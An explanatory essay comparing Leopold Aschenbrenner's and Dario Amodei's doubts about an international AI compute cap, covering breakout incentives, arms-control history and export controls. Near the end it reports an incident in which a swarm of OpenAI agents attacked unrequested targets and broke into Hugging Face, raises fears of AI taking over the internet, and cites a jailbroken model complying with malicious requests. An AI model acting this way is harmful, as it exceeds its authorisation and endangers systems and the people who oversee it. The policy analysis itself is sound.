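# Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and the doubt that an international cap on AI compute could hold

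## What a compute cap is, and what its doubters reject

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on how many AI chips anyone may hold. People who fear that companies will build AI they cannot control have proposed that rival states, above all the United States and China, agree to such caps. Others doubt that such an agreement would hold. Two of the best-known doubters are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI researcher who now runs an investment fund, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Both take the dangers of AI seriously and want the democracies to keep a lead, meaning the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's.

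Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei writes mainly about compute caps. Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea of an international treaty on AI safety, and Amodei rejects a pause in AI development. Neither man opposes all limits, though either position is easy to mistake for that.

### Why the proposals aim at chips

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. They count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication, and the total for a model is its training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four trillion trillion.

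A developer also needs data, skilled people and good algorithms (the recipes for training), but governments would struggle to restrict these. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner estimated that one person could pass the essential recipe to another in a one-hour call. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights can copy them without limit.

Chips are expensive and specialised, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Only a few firms can make them, so an inspector can begin at the factory and follow each batch to its buyer. Large clusters of chips also draw a lot of electricity, which gives investigators another way to find them.

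Supporters of quite different policies start from this fact. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap with the United States. Chhabra was arguing for keeping chips from China, not for a treaty.

Compute is an imperfect target because better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same number of FLOP. Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to such improvements. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable AI over time, even if everyone complies. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict research into algorithms, though inspectors can't count research as they can count chips leaving a factory.

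### Five policies that are easy to confuse

One example of a strict compute cap is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips outside a monitored site. The United States and China would both have to consent, and the drafters expect that together they could bring in nearly every other country. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and whether their owners are training new models on them or only running existing ones.

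A compute threshold can serve a milder purpose. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed that every model above some level of compute undergo mandatory outside testing for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and that the government be able to block its release. Unlike a cap, this would let a company train as large a model as it liked, provided the model passed.

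A **pause** means that developers stop training more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A company or country can pause alone, without anyone's consent or any verification, but its rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A pause by agreement needs the same parties to sign as a cap does, and much the same inspections. A cap set below the level of today's best models, like the one just described, is also a pause for anyone at the frontier, but one set well above that level would stop nobody for some time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

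Amodei has used the word **pacing** since September 2026 to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. Others had used it earlier. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In the version Amodei (2026) sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

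Who must consent depends on how far the pacing extends. One company can act alone. Anthropic, for example, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pacing across the industry requires the consent of the other companies and the support of government, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Worldwide pacing requires Beijing's consent. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises Amodei's position that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China.

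Checking a pacing commitment means examining companies' logs, training processes and internal messages rather than counting chips. Companies have not yet settled what pacing means, so an evaluator has nothing very definite to check. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, by Leicht and Singer (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht asked whether pacing refers to what models can do, to how companies allocate their computing power, or to how they divide resources between serving customers and developing new systems.

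**Export controls** are legal limits, here mainly American, on selling AI chips and chip-making machines to China and some other countries. They don't require China's consent, but they do require the will of the supplying government, the cooperation of allies whose firms make the machinery, and a way to track where the chips end up. They don't limit training at home, and the government that imposed them can relax them at any time. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that Washington scrapped one set of chip-export rules in May 2025, and that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Amodei wants Congress to pass three export-control bills, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

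In a **nonproliferation regime imposed by a leading power**, one side gets ahead first and then sets the terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner wants this kind of regime. His model is the nuclear order after the Second World War, in which, as he describes it, the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with military power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence if China accepted nonproliferation and safety norms. China would still have to consent, but only after it had run out of better options. Verification would mainly mean checking that the countries behind were not building their own superintelligence.

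Anthropic took a looser position in a May 2026 policy paper, writing that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. Amodei differs from Aschenbrenner on timing. He wants Washington to pursue safety coordination with China now, while keeping the export controls, rather than wait until the race is won.

### Three different doubts

"An agreement would never hold" can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

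One doubt is that rivals would not sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to secure a mutual deal. Recent events give this doubt some support. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", and Leicht judged that President Trump was not interested either. But a ministry's reaction within days to a proposal from foreign companies is weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation. Singer attributes the reaction to the current rivalry and thinks it may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

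Another doubt concerns verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. A state might sign and then cheat in secret. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. How serious this problem is depends on what the agreement restricts, because a hall of tens of thousands of chips is much easier to find than an improvement to an algorithm on a researcher's laptop.

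The remaining doubt is about enforcement, meaning what the other parties do to a state that they catch breaking the cap or that stays outside it. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions for reluctant states. But sanctions work slowly, and some people expect superintelligence to confer a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to overpower any rival, even a nuclear-armed one. If a few months' head start were enough for that, a state might attempt a breakout, a fast and usually secret dash past the agreed limit, and be beyond punishment before anyone had organised a response. Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty rests mostly on this fear, although the secrecy of the dash matters to it too. Amodei's stated reservations are more about whether authoritarian governments would cooperate and whether anyone could verify their compliance.

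Resolving one of these doubts may do nothing to resolve the others. Excellent inspectors don't help if a government refuses to sign, and detecting every violation gives little protection if the injured party has no time to respond.

### The two men and their interests

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than its human supervisors. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after, by his own account, he had shared a memo about security with its board. He then published *Situational Awareness* and founded a hedge fund of the same name, which made large bets on AI with borrowed money and nearly collapsed in July 2026. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, and its largest position is Anthropic, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss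 but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. He expects the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A cap that stopped the growth of training would threaten that forecast and the investments he has based on it.

Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, less than two weeks before he published his latest essay on slowing down. His interests conflict. A strict cap would limit what Anthropic can build and sell, but export controls handicap its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown that bound everybody would tend to preserve the current ranking of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed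 to pace it. Amodei himself said one merit of coordinated pacing was that developers would gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

Some of Anthropic's conduct has gone against its commercial interests, though. Six weeks is a long delay when, as Lotz quotes Amodei, the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and the company also refuses customers with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. Both men's commercial interests are a good reason to check their premises closely, but they don't make those premises true or false. The two men are also not entirely independent witnesses, since Aschenbrenner's investors make money when Anthropic does well.

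The table gives their positions as of December 2026. Aschenbrenner's come from his 2024 essays, which predate the debate about pacing, so his entry on pacing is an inference from what he wrote about slowing down.

| Policy | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap agreed with rivals | Rejects, at least while the race is close | On conditions: supports limits on the rate of progress, extended to China as far as compliance can be verified, but no cap that amounts to a pause |
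| Pause | Rejects a pause by treaty; accepts a delay of perhaps six months if the American lead is long enough to pay for it | Rejects, unless he came to think that safe AI was impossible |
| Pacing | On conditions: would move computing power from capabilities to safety research if the lead allows | Accepts, up to the size of the lead over China |
| Export controls | Accepts | Accepts, and wants new legislation |
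| Nonproliferation regime imposed by a leading power | Accepts; this is his goal | On conditions: wants democracies to lead and shape the rules, but seeks safety coordination with China now |

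## Aschenbrenner's argument that an AI treaty would be unstable

Aschenbrenner dismisses the idea of an AI safety treaty in one paragraph and a footnote of Situational Awareness, in a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". The rest of the chapter supplies his reasons. Set out as premises, they are:

1. Superintelligence gives the country that has it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
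2. If AI improves fast enough, a lead of a few months could be sufficient.
3. Governments that take AI seriously enough to fear its dangers will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake.
4. Each government is therefore tempted to break out of an agreement, and afraid that the other will do so first.
5. Arms control lasts only where a cheat has little to gain.

If all five hold, a treaty between close rivals would collapse, and Aschenbrenner calls the hope for one "fanciful". But he limits his claim to a tight race in the early phase around superintelligence, and at one point says only that the odds of a good enough agreement "seem slim".

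His evidence for the decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, in areas such as guided munitions and sensors. He thinks billions of automated scientists could produce a military lead of that size within one to three years. He expects such a lead to work against nuclear weapons too, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

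Aschenbrenner offers less support for the claim that months would be enough to gain a decisive advantage. That claim depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the work on the next. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he was "pretty confident" that two years of superintelligence, with robot factories, would be decisive, but he described an earlier victory only as a possibility. His argument against a treaty depends on that earlier victory, because if a party that cheats must spend two years building factories before it can overpower anyone, the other parties have time to notice and respond.

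The argument also assumes a close race. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete, though many people in 2024 had ruled it out. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for equal performance, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He thought American companies were ahead in algorithms but guarded them so badly that China could easily steal them.

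### Stable and unstable arms control

Nuclear arms control succeeded, in Aschenbrenner's account, because neither superpower had much to gain from cheating. On the podcast he used round numbers. Two countries that cut their arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 can still destroy each other, so it hardly matters if one of them secretly builds 10,000 more, or if a third country builds its first. At zero, a single hidden bomb would change everything. (He dates the cuts to the 1980s, though most came in the following decade.)

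He adds in a footnote that fast-moving technology has the same effect as very low numbers, since a crash programme can leave everyone else behind. He thinks AI on the verge of superintelligence is the extreme case. He told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, "If we can get three months ahead, we win."

Aschenbrenner's argument applies differently to two kinds of agreement, which he doesn't distinguish. Under an agreement to slow down just short of superintelligence, a country that cheated would need little further progress to reach it. Under a strict cap on chips, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it would first have to assemble a large hidden data centre, which takes time. But the strict cap would also leave everyone else with little computing power, so a modest secret stock of chips would give a bigger advantage, and each year better algorithms would shorten the time needed to reach superintelligence.

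Aschenbrenner cites the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, as cases in which disarmament "destabilized, rather than stabilized". He links to a 1987 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, very probably Charles Fairbanks and Abram Shulsky's essay on the history of arms reductions.

The naval treaty fits his theory poorly. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks by offering to scrap 846,000 tons of ships, built and unbuilt, if Britain gave up 583,000 and Japan 449,000, according to figures from Arms Control Wonk (2012). The United States eventually gave up 771,000 tons. The signatories also took what Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, calls a building "holiday", discarding battleships under construction. They still had large fleets afterwards, so by Aschenbrenner's test the treaty should have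 been stable.

Japan did cheat by building ships somewhat larger than the treaty allowed, relying on secrecy and the absence of inspections, according to the defence site 19FortyFive. But building slightly oversized ships is far from a dash for supremacy. According to Legion Magazine, the treaty began to break down about twelve years after the signing and was over by 1936. It ended because Japan gave formal notice in December 1934 that it would leave, which everyone had expected. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), drawing on the naval historian John Jordan, defends the treaty as effective within its limited aims. Costlow is less generous and thinks that arms control typically ratifies what states have already decided to do. If so, the main obstacle to an AI treaty would be getting rivals to want it, rather than preventing breakout.

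The naval case does give one reason for caution about a compute cap. The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers or submarines, and the navies kept competing in those. Developers under a cap on chips could likewise compete by improving their algorithms.

Aschenbrenner's other example, which he gave on the podcast, is the Luftwaffe. Germany built a modern air force in a crash programme and upset the balance of power in Europe. This is much closer to a breakout, although he exaggerates when he says the other European states had disarmed, since Britain and France both had air forces, if ageing ones. The precedent is still awkward for him, because he wants the winner of the AI race to set terms much as the victors of 1918 did when they banned a German air force, and that ban failed once they stopped enforcing it.

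### When cheating pays

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a treaty is worth 0 to a state, a successful breakout is worth 10, and getting caught in time is worth −5. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* on average, or 10 − 15*p*. Cheating is therefore better on average than keeping the treaty unless *p* is at least 2/3.

If superintelligence is decisive, the prize might instead be 100. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 100/105, or about 95%. Few inspectors could promise such a high chance of detection, which is the core of Aschenbrenner's case.

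But the winner of the race may also lose control of the AI. If winning is worth 100 with control and −200 without it, a 30% chance of losing control lowers the expected value of winning to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, and the threshold falls back to 2/3.

| Prize if all goes well | Chance that the winner loses control | Expected prize | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 67% |
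| 100 | 0% | 100 | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 70 | 93% |
| 100 | 20% | 40 | 89% |
| 100 | 30% | 10 | 67% |

*Illustrative figures. Getting caught costs 5, and losing control costs 200.*

A moderate risk of losing control of AI barely lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. A leader who puts the risk at 10% would still need to face a 93% chance of getting caught, while one who puts it above a third would not cheat even if detection were impossible. These decisions depend on how large leaders believe the risk is, whatever its true size.

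A heavier penalty has the same effect as better inspection. With the prize at 100 and no risk of losing control, raising the penalty for getting caught from 5 to 50 also lowers the threshold to 2/3. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it win, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such sabotage would increase the penalty for a breakout and make it less likely to succeed.

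Fear of a rival's cheating, however, makes a treaty less stable. Suppose the prize is still 10, but a state that keeps the treaty runs a 5% risk of its rival breaking out secretly, which would mean a loss of 100, and could remove this risk by cheating first. Compliance is now worth −5, the same as getting caught, so cheating has the higher expected value unless detection is certain. A small amount of distrust can therefore undo a treaty that would hold if the prize were the only reason to cheat.

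### Would the advantage be decisive?

One objection is that leading in AI may bring a smaller advantage than Aschenbrenner assumes. To defeat a nuclear deterrent, an attacker must destroy practically all of it at once, because one surviving submarine can devastate several cities. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment about how AI might undermine deterrence by finding every weapon, disabling command networks or improving missile defence. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that even if deterrence survives, AI could greatly increase nuclear danger by encouraging riskier postures and cutting the time for decisions. In that case the leader in AI would face new dangers without gaining dominance. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over a related possibility, that advanced AI would mainly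 spread destructive power to more actors and leave the nuclear balance as it is.

Others doubt that a win in the AI race would last. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby suggested that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

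Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a brief advantage is enough if the winner uses it. A country that could disable its rivals' weapons and data centres in one season would not need its lead to last. But its government would have to be willing to strike, or at least to threaten to. Leaders could also be tempted to break the treaty just because they believed a lead would give them this power, and the treaty would then fail even if they were wrong.

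Forecasters still disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that outclasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Even a 20% chance is high enough for a government to plan around. But these estimates are about how capable AI will become, not whether a three-month lead would win a war.

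### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premises that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage and that governments understand this, but they argue that these premises make a race self-defeating. A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories while it still can. An AI able to overpower the world's armies would be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and the very rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control. The few people in charge of that AI would also hold this advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

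Aschenbrenner had answered the last point on the podcast. He trusts the constitution and the courts to restrain a government with superintelligence, as they restrain one with nuclear weapons. He thinks the alternative is a company chief executive with the same power. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because a president can't use a warhead to watch the population or replace the police.

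Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint so long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so the agreement would hold even if inspections were very poor.

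The result depends heavily on the 0 assigned to the state left behind. By Aschenbrenner's premises that state loses its independence, which is surely much worse than running in a race it might win. If the 0 becomes −100, a state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman can answer that racing is nearly as disastrous as losing, since it risks both war and loss of control, and the closer the two outcomes are, the less trust a state needs. The dispute is therefore about how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one. Another of their examples shows how little distrust it takes to prevent cooperation. If Washington sees a 10% chance that its own AI escapes control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, Washington will build its own.

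They also explain that arms control is rare, even when everyone would gain from it, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten a country's security. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would escape this problem because it would look different from civilian AI and play no part in the ordinary economy. This was always doubtful, since the companies training the most advanced general models also sell AI to the public and use much the same data centres for both.

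### Do governments see the prize, and who tells them?

The premise that governments will recognise the danger and the prize at the same time is a guess about politics, and China is the obvious test. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Four days after it appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave little detail.

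The same blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If their government thinks the same way, it may not yet see the prize that supposedly makes a treaty impossible. That would leave some time for negotiation, though it would also give Beijing less reason to accept painful limits. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that this time would run out once the technology became impressive enough.

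*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The essay builds on the work of Nathan Sears, who held that states failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because arguments about protecting the nation prevailed over arguments about protecting humanity. The criticism is stronger if the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state races only because it expects its rival to. In that case, a widely read prediction that both will race gives each a reason to do so.

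Aschenbrenner told Patel that his essays were mainly descriptive. The chronology partly supports him, since the United States was already restricting chip sales to China before he published. Katzke and Futerman note that a few months after he published, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. That is consistent with the charge but doesn't prove it, because the commission could have reached the idea without him.

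### A long lead, and then a deal

Aschenbrenner would instead have the United States get well ahead of China first. He argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush through its intelligence explosion because it feared China's. With a two-year lead, he thinks it could use some of that time to work on safety before offering China a deal.

Aschenbrenner described the deal more specifically on the podcast than in the essay. Besides the promises of non-interference and shared benefits, it would include a compute cap, "some ratio of compute that you're allowed to have", which AI systems on each side would help to enforce. He rejects an early treaty between close rivals, but his own plan ends in a later one between unequal parties.

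Aschenbrenner calls American leadership on nuclear weapons "the only path that's been shown to work", but the history is more complicated. In 1946, while it still had a monopoly, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviets had thousands of warheads, and they helped draft it. The superpowers negotiated their limits while both were armed and frightened, and neither had won. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reads the same decades as a case for détente with China now, based on AI arms control.

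The period before China concedes is the most dangerous part of the plan. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secure American lead would provoke China to attack, and that China would hold off only if it thought it could still win, in which case America would have no margin to slow down for safety. They cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military force, though players in a game risk nothing by attacking. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He told Patel that America might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, as it once protected West Berlin. He called that a "terrible option" but thinks a close race would be worse. When Patel wondered whether China could believe an American promise, Aschenbrenner replied, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff," which assumes that both sides already have AI they can trust.

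Two years may not be enough, or even available. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead America has. Lifland would pause first, try very hard for an international deal, and go on building as slowly as possible only if China refused. Theft could also wipe out the lead. Christiano warns that China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, after which American companies could no longer slow down even if their models were going wrong. Aschenbrenner shares that fear and so wants the companies locked down.

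A government doesn't have to settle all this in advance. RAND researchers advise the United States to keep its options open and to build the technology for verifying possible agreements alongside its other preparations (paper summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The United States would lose little by doing so if Aschenbrenner is right, and his own final deal would need the same technology.

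Aschenbrenner appears to have said nothing more in public about treaties in 2025 or 2026, so this section treats his 2024 argument as his view. His forecasting record since then is uneven. Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. His clearest commercial miss was moderate. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an assessment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude, compared his forecast of $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by mid-2026 with a best figure of $60 billion that March. He has tended to be right about matters like the speed of AI progress and wrong about matters like whether Washington and Beijing would break a treaty to get ahead.

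## Amodei's case for export controls and a conditional slowdown

Amodei wants a lead over China as much as Aschenbrenner does, but his argument begins with chips. In two essays and an interview between January 2025 and January 2026, he argued that powerful AI will belong to whoever has millions of advanced chips, and that the United States can stop China from getting that many. By "powerful AI" he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running in millions of copies, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Keeping China short of chips, he argued, would give the democracies a lead and therefore time to be careful. He thought an agreement could not do this because nobody could enforce it. In September 2026 he also called for a slowdown, which he had earlier thought close to hopeless.

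### Chips decide who has powerful AI

The first essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had nearly matched American models in some respects and reported spending only about $6 million to train one of its own. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and some people wondered whether export controls still made sense. Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more.

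Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of any given quality to about a quarter each year, so DeepSeek's low cost was roughly what one should expect. Developers put such savings into better models. If a model costs $100 million to train this year, an equally good one will cost $25 million next year, but a company that still spends $100 million will get one that would have cost $400 million a year earlier. The developer with the most chips therefore stays ahead, even though the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

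Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he thought China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industry into military uses. Otherwise, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a time, with powerful AI only in the United States and allied countries. He said this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

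DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought that smugglers had probably supplied some of them and that the company had bought the rest legally. He didn't think this showed that the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop purchases of that size. He wrote that traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be hard to smuggle physically.

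Smuggling has since gone somewhat beyond his lower figure. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper on competition with China, mentions that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The authorities noticed, as Amodei would have predicted for a sum that large.

Remote access is a more serious gap, since it requires no smuggling. The same paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls cover sales of chips but not remote use. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that remote access worried him less than sales because a government can cut it off at once. By September 2026 he was asking Washington to crack down on it.

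### A lead buys time

Amodei argued on ChinaTalk that a lead would make AI safer. If the United States and China were level, each would have good economic and military reasons to press on, and neither could risk stopping to check its systems. A country two years ahead, the lead Aschenbrenner also hoped for, could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months in front.

Amodei accepted the usual objection to American AI laws, that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. His answer was export controls, which were meant to keep the United States ahead by holding China back. Going faster could also keep it ahead, but would leave less time for care. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

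This reasoning applies only to the country in front. The country behind has good reason to hurry, and Katzke and Futerman warned that it may do something worse if it expects to lose permanently. A national lead also does not by itself stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei thinks that problem is easier to solve than the race between countries, because one law can bind all the companies. He described relations between the United States and China, by contrast, as "Hobbesian international anarchy". In November 2026 he was still proposing such a law for the companies.

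### Nobody could make the autocracies stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies did, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on, because AI is so valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if the democracies withheld chips and chip-making machines from their rivals and used the time gained to take more care. He expected this to work for a few years at most, since China would eventually make its own chips.

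Anthropic's paper gives a safety reason why it matters who leads in AI. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If the careful developers stopped, less careful ones might take their place.

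Amodei's claim about enforcement is his nearest to an argument against a compute cap, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about chips. If the democracies can deny China the chips it needs, they already have a way to punish a state that breaks an agreement, at least until Chinese factories catch up. The threat would be weak against a state that had already stockpiled enough chips, and China would want a comparable way to punish the United States. But these are problems in designing an agreement, not evidence that enforcement is impossible.

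Amodei had not ruled out cooperation. He told ChinaTalk that a convincing demonstration of danger to every country might change what both governments were willing to do, and that people who wanted a pause should work on producing that evidence first. He thought that without such evidence, treaties might make things 10% safer, which he considered worth having. The January essay made an exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want terrorists to have them.

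### What changed in 2026

In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. It would gradually admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

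The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. Amodei can answer that the coalition is meant to grow, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and he regards the Chinese Communist Party as the government most likely to practise it. China, whose membership would matter most, is therefore among the countries least likely to qualify.

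On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and broke into Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

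His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in the democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

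The essay combined this offer with a demand for tighter controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

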